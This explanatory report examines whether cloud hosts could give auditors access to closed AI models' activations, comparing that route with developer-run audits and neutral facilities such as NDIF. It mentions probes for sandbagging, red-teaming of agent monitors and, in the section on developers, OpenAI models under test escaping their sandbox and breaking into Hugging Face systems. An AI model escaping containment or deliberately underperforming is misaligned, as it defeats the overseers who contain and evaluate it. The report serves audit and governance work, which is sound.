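# Cloud hosting platforms as a channel for interpretability access to third-party AI models

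## The parties, the access and the ways a model is hosted

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces text. Researchers need to read the model's internal numbers, which is easy if anyone can download the model. But most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the companies that make them sell their use over the internet and keep the models themselves. An outsider who wants to check a closed model for dangerous abilities or hidden behaviour can usually only send it questions and read the answers.

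Three large cloud companies, Amazon (through AWS), Google and Microsoft, sell access to other companies' closed models and often run those models in their own data centres. When they do, the cloud company's machines compute the model's internal numbers, and the cloud company could in principle let an outside examiner read them there without giving anyone a copy of the model. How realistic this is depends on who controls the machine, who controls the software on it, and what each party is trying to protect.

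### The four parties and their secrets

The developer is the company that trains a model and owns its weights, the learned numbers that define it. Anthropic develops the Claude models and OpenAI the GPT models. Developers guard the weights most closely. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a thief could run a stolen model without restrictions, remove its safety measures and retrain it for harmful ends, all for a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Developers also have smaller secrets: the model's architecture, the make-up of its training data and the weak points of its safety filters. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that people who examine models for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

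The host is the company whose data centres run the model. It has its own serving software, which it would rather not show to rivals, and it has promised its customers that their prompts and the model's replies will stay private. Activations carry information about the text the model is reading, so an audit tool that copied them out indiscriminately would expose customers' data as well as the model.

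Auditors are outside people or organisations that examine models. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, name several: Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals; METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial general tasks; and Irregular, which tests their cybersecurity abilities. Government institutes do similar work, and the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The main thing auditors need to keep secret is their test material. A developer that saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass, and some of the material, such as working methods for getting past a safety filter, would be dangerous whoever had it.

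Another party is the chip maker, such as NVIDIA, which supplies many kinds of hosts. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, so each is both a host and a chip maker. The chip maker does not see the traffic, but it holds the secret keys that it builds into some chips at manufacture. A chip can use its key to sign a statement of what code it is running, so anyone who obtained the keys could forge that statement.

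Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, with support from Google, which develops models, hosts them and makes chips. They sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories. Theft of the model is first, and the list also includes less conspicuous failures such as stolen passwords, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the audit has ended.

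### Weights, activations and gradients

A model consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Take a layer with two inputs and two units, and give it the input (1, 2). The first unit has the weights 3 and −1, and the second has the weights 1 and 1:

- first unit: 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1
- second unit: 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3

The four numbers 3, −1, 1 and 1 are the layer's weights. Training set them, and they stay the same whatever the model reads. The pair (1, 3) is the layer's activations. They exist only while the model processes this input, and another input would produce others. (Real layers usually include a further step, such as replacing negative results with zero, which would change nothing here.)

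Suppose the model now computes a score for answering "yes" by doubling the first activation and subtracting the second, which gives 2 × 1 − 3 = −1. A gradient measures how much that score would change relative to a small change in one number earlier in the calculation. Raising the first activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, so its gradient is 2. The gradient for the second activation is −1. Inputs and weights have gradients too. Raising the first input by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the first activation and 0.1 to the second, so the score rises by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and the gradient is 5. The gradient for the second input is −3. Changing the weight of 3 to 3.1 would raise the score by 0.2.

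Even this toy example shows why developers hesitate to give this access. Someone who had the activations for two suitably different inputs could work out the four weights. The input (1, 2) and its activations (1, 3) are not enough, because many other sets of weights give the same result. The gradients of the score with respect to the activations, 2 and −1, are the weights of the next step. Real models have billions of weights and far more complicated layers, so inferring their weights is much harder.

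Three methods recur in discussions of what an auditor would do with such numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive ones. In the toy layer, a probe might learn to subtract the first activation from the second and raise an alarm when the result exceeds 1. Here the result is 2, so it would raise the alarm. Charnock and colleagues note that probes may help to catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

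In steering, a researcher changes the activations while the model is running and observes how its behaviour changes. Adding (2, 0) to the toy activations turns them into (3, 3), and the score for "yes" rises from −1 to 3. If adding a vector reliably makes a model lie more often, the researcher has some evidence that the vector's direction is related to lying.

Gradient-based attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. One simple version multiplies each input by its gradient. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and their gradients are 5 and −3, the first input contributes 5 to the score and the second contributes −6. These add up to the whole score of −1 in this example, but in a large model the method gives only an approximation.

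### Levels of access

Auditors need access to the model, background information and enough time to use it, and they negotiate with developers for all three. Charnock and colleagues combine these into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes the model access of the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers; earlier versions from training; a version without training to refuse harmful requests; the model's written reasoning; safety filters switched on or off | System prompt; topics left out of the training data; brief assertions about the developer's own tests; how the safety filters work and how well | At least 20 business days |
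| AL2 | Further training on the auditor's data; choice of how the model picks its words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Settings for tools and word choice; a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits; further training towards a goal that the auditor defines; direct use of the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

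Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next piece of text, and log-probabilities are those scores turned into probabilities on a logarithmic scale. Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to three standards in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. They concede that the Code leaves room for other readings, and their matching does not establish what the law requires a developer to provide. In practice, outside evaluators had less access than the table describes. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had a week or less. When Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

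The levels do not fit interpretability well. Charnock and colleagues describe AL2 as grey-box access, meaning a partial view of the internals, and in their longer list of methods they count reading a model's activations as grey-box. But they include activations only at AL3, alongside gradients. An auditor who can read activations but has no access to the weights therefore falls between the two levels. A cloud host might plausibly provide this kind of access.

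Definitions of white-box access also differ. Charnock and colleagues use the term for access that lets someone change a model's internal state and obtain its gradients, even through a remote interface that never releases the weights. Under their definition, a probe needs only grey-box access, while steering and attribution need white-box access. Hurel and colleagues reserve "white-box" for full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents, so an auditor who steers a model remotely without receiving the weights would still have grey-box access. This second definition suits the question of cloud hosting better because it depends on whether the auditor gets the weights, and releasing the weights is what developers fear most.

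### Who runs the model

Computers can encrypt data on disk and in transit across a network, but they ordinarily have to decrypt it to compute with it. So while a model answers a question, its weights and activations are readable in working memory, mostly that of the specialised chips that do the heavy arithmetic. Elsiejang1 lists the software that can access working memory: the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several tenants) and the cloud company's administrative tools. The machine's owner therefore has some technical means of reading that memory, whatever the contract allows, unless the hardware blocks the owner's access with a secure enclave.

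What varies is the software that sits on top. In late 2026 the main ways to buy Claude and GPT models through the three clouds included these:

| Service | Whose machines | Who runs the serving software |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
| Claude and GPT on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Anthropic managed" | Google | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud, "Google managed" | Google | Google |
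| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | Anthropic |

#### The developer's software on rented machines

Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service in which AWS checks who the customer is, controls access and sends the bill, while Anthropic operates everything that touches the model. The computation runs on AWS infrastructure, although Anthropic may still run it elsewhere for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes a counterpart, an "Anthropic managed" version that runs in Google's cloud.

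Here the developer holds the weights and controls the serving software. The host owns the layers underneath and might be able to read memory through them, but it did not write that software and does not operate it. To give an auditor orderly access to activations, the host would need the developer to build the tool or help build it.

Microsoft Foundry offers two versions of Claude, both operated by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. The "Hosted on Azure" version runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, which makes Microsoft the host. The "Hosted on Anthropic" version runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, so Microsoft has no model memory to read or show an auditor. The Anthropic-hosted version came first, as a preview. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* announced the Azure version with two models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, and the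 number has since grown to seven. The most capable families, Fable and Mythos, remain available only on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Microsoft cannot give an auditor access to them.

#### The host's managed service

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the whole stack, and the developer supplies a model for AWS to run. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each developer's models and that the developers cannot enter these accounts. For example, Anthropic owns the Claude weights but cannot enter the AWS-controlled account that holds a working copy of them.

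AWS also controls the serving software. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that every Bedrock model runs on an engine called Mantle, and AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* says that Mantle serves "the latest GPT, Claude, and open-weight models". OpenAI's closed models are therefore in the same position on Bedrock as Anthropic's.

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* claims that the engine leaves AWS's operators no technical means of reading customer data. If that is true, a curious employee could not read the memory. But AWS writes the engine, so it could still build a version that exports activations. This version would not have to break the promise to customers if it exported only activations from an auditor's own prompts, because the auditor would then be the customer. However, AWS would be adding a way to get data out of a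 system that it markets as having none.

The terms of the service can also change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June 2026, customers could use it only if they agreed to share their prompts and the model's replies with Anthropic. The security firm Securosis, in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, objected that Bedrock had been worth paying for because developers never saw customers' data. AWS has since reversed the policy, and the October version of its *Data retention* states that AWS shares no content with developers and that AWS staff do any human review a developer requires. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the remaining exceptions to zero operator access. AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, with some customers exempt until the end of 2026, and its staff may read what an automatic classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed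 models, it keeps only flagged traffic, for automated checks. So a host already inspects how customers use a developer's model, on terms the developer helped set, though it inspects text rather than activations.

Google runs a similar service. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* names Google as the operator and lists models including Fable 5.2 and, for selected customers, Mythos 5.2. Google therefore operates the software that runs the same models Microsoft can sell but not run. In July 2026 Google Cloud described inference, the running of a trained model, as the layer where prompts, completions and "intermediate state" pass through the serving stack. Google does not define "intermediate state" in this marketing copy, but the term presumably includes activations. Google gives Claude and Mistral as examples of outside models that it offers as a managed service, but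 does not mention GPT among them.

Microsoft likewise hosts some of the models in its catalogue itself and manages the interface to them, but Claude is not one of them. Azure customers have traditionally used OpenAI's models through a service that Microsoft ran, which would group those models with the ones on Bedrock and not with Claude in Foundry. It is less certain that this holds for every recent GPT model.

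#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so the host has a copy and anyone else can get one. AWS lists several ways to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and stresses that the model works independently of DeepSeek's own data systems. On a managed service, the host still controls the serving software and the machine's memory, but on a plain rented server, the customer installs the software. An auditor can therefore rent a server, load the weights and record whatever activations and gradients the work requires without asking the developer for access.

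## The case for cloud hosts as the channel

An auditor can examine an open-weight model on a rented server by loading the weights onto it. With a closed model, someone has to give the auditor access. The developer could send the weights to an outside laboratory, but that creates another copy to guard. It could build its own audit service, but then the company being audited would control the tools. Using the cloud host seems to avoid both problems.

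### What the host already has

The host's first advantage is that it already has the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing model theft, notes that weights stay in the chips' memory for long periods and that a single deployment may answer millions of requests with the same copy. The paper treats this as a danger because an intruder can observe the same data repeatedly. It is convenient for an audit, however, because the developer has already accepted the risk of keeping a copy there, and the auditor needs only a narrow route to some of the numbers that copy produces. That route also carries a risk, but it does not give thieves a second site to attack.

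Each cloud company also typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator can reach many developers through a few companies, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues. Audit tools might similarly reach many models through one host. If AWS gave Mantle, its serving engine, a function for exporting activations, that function might work for every model on Bedrock. A shared interface could standardize how auditors request a layer's activations and the format they receive them in, but auditors would still generally need a separate probe for each model, since one trained on Claude's activations is unlikely to work on GPT's.

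Hosts also already do much of the administration an audit requires, including keeping records it needs. According to Heim and colleagues, hosts collect customers' names, payment details and network addresses, record how many hours each customer uses the hardware, and meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A host that meters outgoing data could presumably also cap it.

Hosts also sell confidential computing. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) names Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent among the companies that rent out confidential virtual machines. But Elsiejang1 learned at a workshop in October 2025 that Google's own AI chips did not yet support confidential computing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves that ran safety benchmarks and signed the results. Running the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary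 processing on the same kind of general-purpose chip, and 21.7 times as much as processing on AI chips.

The host can also help check that the audited model is the one customers use, a problem in every audit of a closed model. A developer that prepares a special copy for the auditor might, by accident or design, supply a version with different training or filters. The host knows which files its servers load, so it could compute a hash of the audited copy and the customer copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any number in the file changes, and confirm that the two match. Microsoft has built something close to this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Azure's confidential inference service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt, and outsiders can verify the policy through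 attestation.

However, this means relying on the host's reports, which could be wrong or dishonest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way to check the output of hosted models, treats the cloud company as the attacker. Gloria Z points out that attestation covers only one deployment, so the machine's operator could start a second virtual machine with a different model or without the monitoring. A host has less reason than a developer to hide a model's faults, but it might cut corners to save money.

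### Heim and colleagues on compute providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* is the fullest argument for giving cloud companies a part in AI regulation, and it is a useful source for proposals for host-run audits. Heim and colleagues call these companies compute providers and give them four roles.

| Role | What the host would do | Feasibility, as Heim and colleagues judged it in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
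| Securer | Protect weights, algorithms and data from theft | Probably sufficient against opportunists, but not against well-resourced experts |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who uses how much computing power | High, since hosts already do it |
| Verifier | Check who customers are, whether they are training or running a model, and how much computing they use | Likely for large workloads; checking the code or data would require reading it |
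| Enforcer | Limit or cut off customers who break the rules | High for whole accounts; blocking a particular model would require reading code or data |

The verifier relies on signs visible from outside the computation and doesn't need to read activations, although its role sounds closest to an audit. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with distinctive traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt that this accuracy would carry over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers who tested the classifiers mostly ran the workloads themselves under unusually uniform conditions. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

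Heim and colleagues consider a more intrusive version, in which the host reads a customer's code and data to check details such as which evaluation the customer ran. They reject it, writing that "this level of access is not acceptable". They explain that cloud companies look at customer data only with permission, to maintain the machines, or when legally compelled. A developer's activations would surely fall under the same rule. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that sell ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they say the four roles could help regulate those services. The paper is therefore mainly about rented machines and largely leaves out services such as Bedrock, where the host could most easily build an audit tool.

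For detailed checks, the paper favors confidential computing, which might let a developer prove that it had run an evaluation and obtained a certain result while revealing nothing else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated this in production. The paper therefore offers little support for host-run access to activations. It supports having hosts report the size and owner of a computation, and it treats the contents as the customer's secret. However, it objects to access without permission, which leaves room for schemes in which the developer agrees.

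### Proposals that come closer

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests that security features in AI chips could let outside auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights. The auditors would rely more on the chip than on the company operating it.

The nearest thing to a host's own proposal comes from Tinfoil, a small company that rents out secure enclaves. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes Tinfoil's work with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The developer brings the weights and the software that runs them, the auditor brings test data and code, and both agree in advance on what will run. The enclave runs it, and attestation proves to each side that nothing else ran. Pour Demain's design lets the auditor read activations, steer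 the model, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which specialised parts of the model handle each piece of text. Egress rules limit what the auditor can take away.

Pour Demain tried the arrangement on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. With interpretability tools attached, confidential computing slowed the model by about a third, mostly because of how the tools make the model run. Serving software normally records the steps for producing a piece of text and replays them with a single instruction. The tools cannot read activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send each step to the AI chips separately, and in an enclave it has to encrypt that traffic. In the published timings, the tools and encryption together made a run take almost five times as long, up from 0.445 seconds on ordinary serving software to 2.168 seconds. An auditor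 could accept that delay on a separate deployment, but a host could hardly impose it on paying customers.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* sets out a similar plan, with a standard interface that would expose useful signals but not raw weights. It offers three ways of arranging the machines, each distributing trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. According to the paper, the confidential hardware is ready for production, while the audit interface is still a design that someone has to build and test.

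These plans need the developer's cooperation and are meant to keep the host from seeing anything. No author or company appears to defend the full version of the idea, in which a host decides on its own to read a closed model's activations and show them to an auditor. Supporters defend parts of it. Heim and colleagues want hosts to verify their customers, and Tinfoil wants to rent out the computing environment in which an audit takes place. Google DeepMind (2026) has run a double-blind evaluation on Google Cloud's confidential machines, though it involved benchmark questions rather than activations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) endorses secure audit infrastructure in general and notes a gap between what is possible and what anyone has implemented.

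*Double Blind Evals* (2026) finds that the main obstacle is now the effort of legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing. A host that has contracts with many developers might settle standard terms once and reuse them. Gloria Z argues that companies are already building verifiable private AI because customers want it, so auditors could use technology that others have paid for. Security specialists want it too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks confidential computing fourth in importance, based on the views of industry and government experts.

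### Open-weight models as the working case

A host could already offer access to the internals of open-weight models without asking the developer, provided it respects the licence. At least one company, the interpretability firm Goodfire, has done so. In December 2024 it launched Ember, which it called the first hosted interface of its kind. Ember ran Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and its early users included the auditor Apollo Research.

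Ember's interface centred on features, patterns of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts such as "conciseness". Goodfire found them with sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained to break activations down into such patterns. Customers could inspect the features and steer the model by strengthening or weakening them. In one demonstration, Goodfire detected attempts to bypass the model's safety training and strengthened the feature for refusal in response. The company reported that this made the model much more resistant to such attempts without slowing it down. In another, it used three features, including "business expansion", to classify the sentiment of financial texts with 75 per cent accuracy. These were the vendor's own demonstrations, and the second result is modest, but they show that a host can sell probes and steering as an ordinary online service.

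Ember also shows how a host can limit what an auditor sees. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* says that the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and that safety researchers could apply to see them. An auditor looking for hidden malice would want those features. An auditor whom Goodfire turned down could download Llama and start again, but could not do the same with a closed model.

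Goodfire is now folding this work into a newer platform, Silico, which it offers on request, according to API Evangelist's directory entry *Goodfire*. The jobs site Simplify mentions an October 2026 launch in which Baseten, a company that hosts models for businesses, placed Goodfire's technology inside customers' systems. If that is accurate, commercial hosts may be starting to treat interpretability as a normal feature.

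The software is not much of an obstacle. Many hosts run models with vLLM, a free program. In *vLLM Hook v0*, Ko and Chen (2026) said it gave users too little control over a model's internal states, and they released a plug-in that gives access to them. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now describes a built-in way to save activations while a model runs. This feature exists partly because of work on speed. Some systems generate text faster by having a small model guess the next words from the large model's activations, and vLLM could already pass those activations along. Research tools such as NNsight and vLLM-Lens go further.

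Even so, there is little sign that the three large clouds sell anything like Ember on their managed services. UK AISI's *Model Providers*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software, lists Bedrock, Amazon's SageMaker and Azure AI as cloud services, but includes two interpretability libraries only among the options for running a model locally. This is weak evidence, because the list covers only what that software can connect to. Customers can still install such tools on a rented server. Similarly, according to an answer in *Inference providers*, a thread on the forum of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a customer with a dedicated endpoint can rewrite the code that determines what is returned, whereas the shared service is "a black box".

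Open-weight hosting therefore proves that the engineering works, but it cannot show whether developers would be safe from theft, because the weights are already public.

### What the argument assumes

The case for host-run access depends on auditors being able to learn something from a model's internals that they cannot learn by questioning it. If they could find the same faults with black-box access, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of outside evaluations, a route into the host's machines would add risk for no benefit.

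Someone also has to limit what leaks, because activations can reveal a model's weights, as the toy layer showed. A host would have to find a limit strict enough to protect a real model but loose enough to allow useful work, and such a limit may not exist for every method.

The host must then be either trustworthy or unable to see inside the model, which partly undercuts the case for using cloud hosts. If the developer trusts the host, the host can read the activations and pass them on. If an enclave shuts the host out, the host is supplying secure hardware that any company with suitable chips could also supply, as Tinfoil does. The big clouds would keep their contracts and their knowledge of what customers receive, but they would lose much of their advantage as a channel. Developers may prefer to shut them out in any case. *CloakLM* proposes to scramble the layout of the chips' memory so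 that an intruder, including one at the host, cannot easily reconstruct the model. The same defence would hinder a host that tried to read activations from the underlying hardware.

Finally, the host needs permission to read the memory, as well as the ability. A developer that objected could withdraw the model, and Anthropic's arrangement with Microsoft shows that a developer can reach a host's customers without running its model on the host's hardware.

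## The case for developers or neutral facilities instead

An audit through a cloud host needs the developer's consent anyway, so it may be simpler to ask the developer for access too. Alternatively, an operator that neither builds nor sells models could run the machines, so that nobody with a commercial stake in the result controls the tools. Both approaches are more developed than audits through a cloud company.

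### What the developer can add

An auditor who wants to train a probe must choose where in the model to read the activations. The published code for an open-weight model shows how many layers it has and how they connect, but an auditor of a closed model has to ask for these details. A host that runs the serving software, as AWS does on Bedrock, must know much of the architecture but is unlikely to know how the developer trained the model.

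Training history can change what an interpretability result means. Suppose a probe detects that a model treats an auditor's questions as a test. The developer may have trained the model on published descriptions of such tests or rewarded it for spotting trick questions, or the model may have picked up the habit without anyone intending it. The activations could look much the same in each case. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found that researchers often could not draw conclusions from what they observed because they knew too little about a model's architecture or training.

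Developers also have models that hosts never serve: earlier versions from training, versions that do not refuse harmful requests, and new models that only their own staff use. Some serious recent failures involved internal models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI models under internal test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. An auditor limited to the models on sale could not have examined these models beforehand.

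The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large developers, says in its 2025 report on outside assessments that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical copy of the model and complete notes on the procedure. It adds that some tests depend on infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. These constraints favour having auditors work on the developer's machines. That conclusion also suits the Forum's members, who in its account decide when to call in assessors and how deeply they look.

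The law gives developers another reason to want control. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and a company that is responsible for an audit will want a say in how it is arranged.

### From structured access to research interfaces

Developer-run access began as a way to control customers. In 2022, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described "structured access" as a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Bucknall and Trager quote the definition, "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". The control is meant to stop users from doing harm with the system, deliberately or by accident, and from altering or reproducing it to escape the restrictions.

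Auditors may need to provoke harmful behaviour, switch off filters or retrain the model, which ordinary customer interfaces are partly designed to prevent. A developer that wants to give auditors access therefore has to build them a separate interface or make exceptions to the existing one.

Bucknall and Trager tried to find the minimum access outside researchers need to do useful work. They counted how often published safety papers relied on each form of access and interviewed researchers about what they needed most. They recommended that developers build "research APIs", interfaces that would give trusted outsiders functions that paying customers do not get.

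| Group | What the researcher can do | Among the recommended core functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically; see logits and probabilities; choose how the model picks its words | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on examples, towards a custom goal, or by reward | Yes, at least on examples |
| Inspecting | Read weights, activations, attention patterns and gradients | No |
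| Modifying | Change weights or activations in place | No |
| Background | See training data and versions from during training; compare related models; learn about architecture and training | Partly: model information and related models |

The recommendations also include stable versions, so that a researcher can finish a study after the developer has released something newer.

Some researchers had already dropped projects on behaviour that appears only in the most capable models, because they could not get enough access to those models. Evaluators were less constrained, since most of their tests only required asking a model questions and reading its answers, though they preferred to fine-tune the model first. Interpretability was among the most demanding fields because its methods often require reading and changing a model's internals. The interviewees agreed that mature interpretability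 methods would be especially valuable for judging a model's abilities and safety, but disagreed about whether such methods were within reach.

That disagreement may explain why Bucknall and Trager list activations and gradients among the things researchers use, but leave both out of their recommended core functions. They expected access to internals to become more important if the field developed reliable, standard methods. Those priorities were sensible in 2023, but a developer could have built everything they asked for and still given interpretability researchers very little.

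Most of the list also does not depend on who owns the machines. A cloud host could supply logits, keep an old version running or offer fine-tuning, which the large clouds already sell for some models. But it could not describe the training data or supply a family of related models unless the developer provided the information and the models. An audit run on the host's machines would therefore still need information from the developer.

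### Auditors inside the company

Hurel and colleagues treat secure outside access as an arrangement between the developer and the evaluator. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including people from the large developers. Their report sorts access into six types, from ordinary queries through model internals to computing infrastructure, and rates how severe each of seven dangers would be for each type. It assigns each proposed safeguard to the developer, the evaluator or both. It gives hosts no duties, although a cloud company owns the computing infrastructure for many closed models.

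The omission of cloud hosts is weak evidence against host-run audits, since it may not reflect an objection to them. Developers and evaluators negotiate with each other, and the cloud company is usually a supplier in the background. But a host-run audit would require redistributing duties among the three. For example, if AWS issued an auditor's password for Bedrock, AWS would have to cancel it when the audit ended.

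Developers have started to bring evaluators into their offices. Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get much the same access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its employees have. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Evaluators on site can examine sensitive systems under physical controls that a remote connection lacks, and can ask the engineers about anything unexpected. They will also see more secrets, including some by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they take off the premises, and imposing cooling-off periods by contract.

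The early trials were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators working on site can evidently still have less access to a model than any academic has to Llama.

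The heads of both companies have since promised evaluators employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show evaluators this information and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six employees received workspace and company equipment, while Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions.

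Anthropic soon used that authority heavily. METR spent the late summer and autumn studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and in November published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on site for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

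A cloud host could hardly have supported this study. It might know how much computing power Anthropic rents from it, but it does not have Anthropic's internal benchmark results and cannot offer Anthropic's researchers for interviews.

However, outsiders cannot check most of the case for METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that confidential details could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate whether a finding depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These protections matter, but Anthropic's right was much broader than the "narrowly defined" one that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

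Anthropic's power to redact did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome judgement. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had read a private version of the company's August report. The reviewers agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

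Redaction could be more damaging to a study of a model's internals. Suppose an auditor reports that a probe on a certain layer detects deception in 90 per cent of cases. The choice of layer and the way the auditor trained the probe might reveal details of the architecture, so the developer could ask the auditor to remove them from the report. Other researchers would then have no way to judge the 90 per cent figure. The same might well happen with a host-run audit, because the developer could write a right to request redactions into its contract with the host.

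METR's assessments have so far covered monitoring, an incident and the pace of research, but not activations. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether a model's aims match its developer's. At a company with its own interpretability team, that access would presumably include the model's internals. If developers follow this principle, an embedded auditor could use tools the company has already built for its own model, and nobody would need to send activations to another organisation.

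### Operators with no model to sell

Academics can already experiment on the internals of large models at a public facility, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). A team at Northeastern University leads it, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers submit experiments through a programming tool called NNsight, and NDIF runs them on a shared copy of the model. They can read activations, obtain gradients and change the model's internals as it runs, without holding the weights.

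NDIF serves open-weight models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), by its founder David Bau, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights. Anyone can download such a model, but most academics lack the hardware and engineers to run experiments on one with more than about 100 billion weights. NDIF solves that problem by sharing the machines. Like Goodfire's Ember, it has not had to protect secret weights.

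Under Bau's plan, the same standards could later support safety audits, and several operators could offer the same interface. Some would have technical safeguards for closed models, and others would be disinterested parties whom both sides could trust. Bau argues that neutrality matters to companies that adapt a model with their own data, as well as to auditors. These companies are reluctant to show their data to a large developer that might compete with them, and a neutral operator would have no reason to exploit it. The plan doesn't rule out cloud companies, which could presumably adopt the interface too.

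To protect closed weights, Bau proposes a tight limit on how much data may leave the facility. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up about 2 terabytes. If the operator capped downloads at 10 gigabytes a day across all users, they would need 200 days to copy the model, even if they all conspired and downloaded nothing else. Bau expects ordinary research to need only small downloads, because users could do most of their calculations inside the facility. The limit slows outright copying of the weights, but it does not by itself prevent someone from working out some of them from the results.

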